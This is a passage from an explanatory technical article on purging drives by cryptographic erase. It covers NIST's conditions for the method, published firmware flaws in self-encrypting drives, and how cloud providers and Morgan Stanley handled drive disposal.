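The owner can also purge a drive by cryptographic erase, which destroys the key and leaves the ciphertext in place. This takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting an 8 TB drive at 2 GB per second takes more than an hour. It also covers spare flash and worn-out blocks, provided everything in them is encrypted. Swap encrypted with a volatile key is cryptographically erased automatically whenever the machine loses power.

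The method works only under certain conditions.

Cryptographic erase requires that the drive encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it. The draft rules out the method if someone saved sensitive data and then turned on encryption without first sanitising the drive, or if nobody knows whether this happened. Morgan Stanley's branch devices failed this condition, so destroying their keys would have left the older plaintext readable. An Ubuntu laptop whose swap encryption began working only after an update also fails it. Older plaintext may remain on the chips even if the laptop has since overwritten every address in the swap partition.

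The owner must also destroy every copy of the key, or of a wrapping key that protects it, including backups and copies held in escrow. NIST is cautious about software disk encryption because such programs often store their keys on the same disk, where other software can reach them. It recommends combining cryptographic erase with another method unless the owner is confident all the copies are gone. A volatile swap key has no saved copies to track down, although a crash dump or a host's snapshot of the guest's memory could contain it.

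Finally, the encryption has to be sound. An attacker will guess the key if that is easier than breaking the cipher, so a 256-bit key offers little protection when the drive generated it from predictable numbers.

### Drives that encrypt themselves

Self-encrypting drives seem to meet these conditions well. They encrypt everything as they write it, the user can't turn this off, and the drive holds the key and can replace it on command. Setting a password locks the drive without re-encrypting the data. In a good design, the drive derives a second key from the password and uses it to encrypt the data key, so the drive can't decrypt anything until someone enters the password.

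In 2018, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University published an analysis of the firmware in several Crucial and Samsung drives. On some models, the password had no cryptographic connection to the data key. The drive only compared the password with a stored value, and it could have used the key without the password. The researchers altered the firmware through a debugging port so that it accepted any password, and the drive decrypted its data.

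This flaw would expose the data on a locked drive that was stolen or sold without being erased. It wouldn't necessarily defeat a cryptographic erase, because a drive that actually replaces its data key can't decrypt the old data, whether or not the password check works.

The Samsung 840 EVO had a flaw that could matter more for erasure. It stored its key information in wear-levelled flash. When the owner set a password, the drive wrote a protected version to a new location, and the old unprotected version could remain on the chips. If a drive handles its data key this way during a cryptographic erase, the old key may survive along with the data it encrypted. Because a cryptographic erase can leave the ciphertext on the chips, it is safe only if the drive stores its keys where it can erase them.

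In 2015, researchers reported that some Western Digital external drives had generated predictable data keys because they used a weak random number generator. An attacker could try the possible keys in a practical amount of time, so destroying the drive's own copy of the key would not have protected the data.

These flaws also affected software encryption, because BitLocker by default relied on a drive's own encryption if the drive offered it. Microsoft changed this default in 2019, and BitLocker now normally encrypts the data itself. An owner can also use both drive and software encryption. If the guest or the server encrypts its swap with a volatile key, a flaw in the drive's encryption exposes only ciphertext from that swap.

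The draft tells US federal agencies to use encryption modules that have passed the government's FIPS 140 validation, and advises other buyers to get a report from the manufacturer on how the drive creates, stores and destroys keys. A buyer can't test most of this by reading the drive after an erase, because ciphertext looks the same whether or not its key survives.

### Drives in a provider's data centre

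A cloud customer never handles the drives. AWS says it follows NIST's guidelines and keeps storage that held customer data under its control until decommissioning is complete. Microsoft also refers to NIST's guidelines. Google says it tracks each drive, wipes it, checks the result, and destroys any drive it can't wipe.

Customers can't check these promises for their own data. A virtual disk usually occupies parts of many physical drives, with copies on others, and the provider doesn't tell the customer which ones. Large providers give customers reports by independent auditors, who typically test samples of disposal records. These reports are better evidence than a provider's own statement, but they don't show what happened to the drive that held a particular page.

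Morgan Stanley's records show that a certificate of destruction can prove little by itself. In 2017 the same movers handled 61 servers in New Jersey and supplied a certificate that didn't identify the 244 hard drives inside them. The corrected version listed serial numbers that didn't match the firm's records, because each drive had more than one serial number and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives were already gone, so Morgan Stanley had to ask the manufacturers which numbers belonged to it. For the 8,000 backup tapes from 2016, the firm's only evidence of destruction was an email whose lot number didn't match.

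NIST notes that cryptographic erase may be the only practical way to purge cloud storage. A customer who controls the key can request its deletion and keep the log entry as evidence that the key service accepted the request. On AWS, the deletion takes effect after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which the customer can cancel it. The customer still has to trust that AWS has destroyed every copy.

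On AWS's newer machines, hardware encrypts the temporary local solid-state drives and automatically destroys the keys when the customer stops or terminates the virtual machine. This suits swap well, but AWS's hardware holds the keys. The owner of a confidential virtual machine can also encrypt swap inside the guest, using dm-crypt with a random key. The owner can then inspect the guest's software to confirm that it never saves the key, without knowing which drives held the swap or who bought them.
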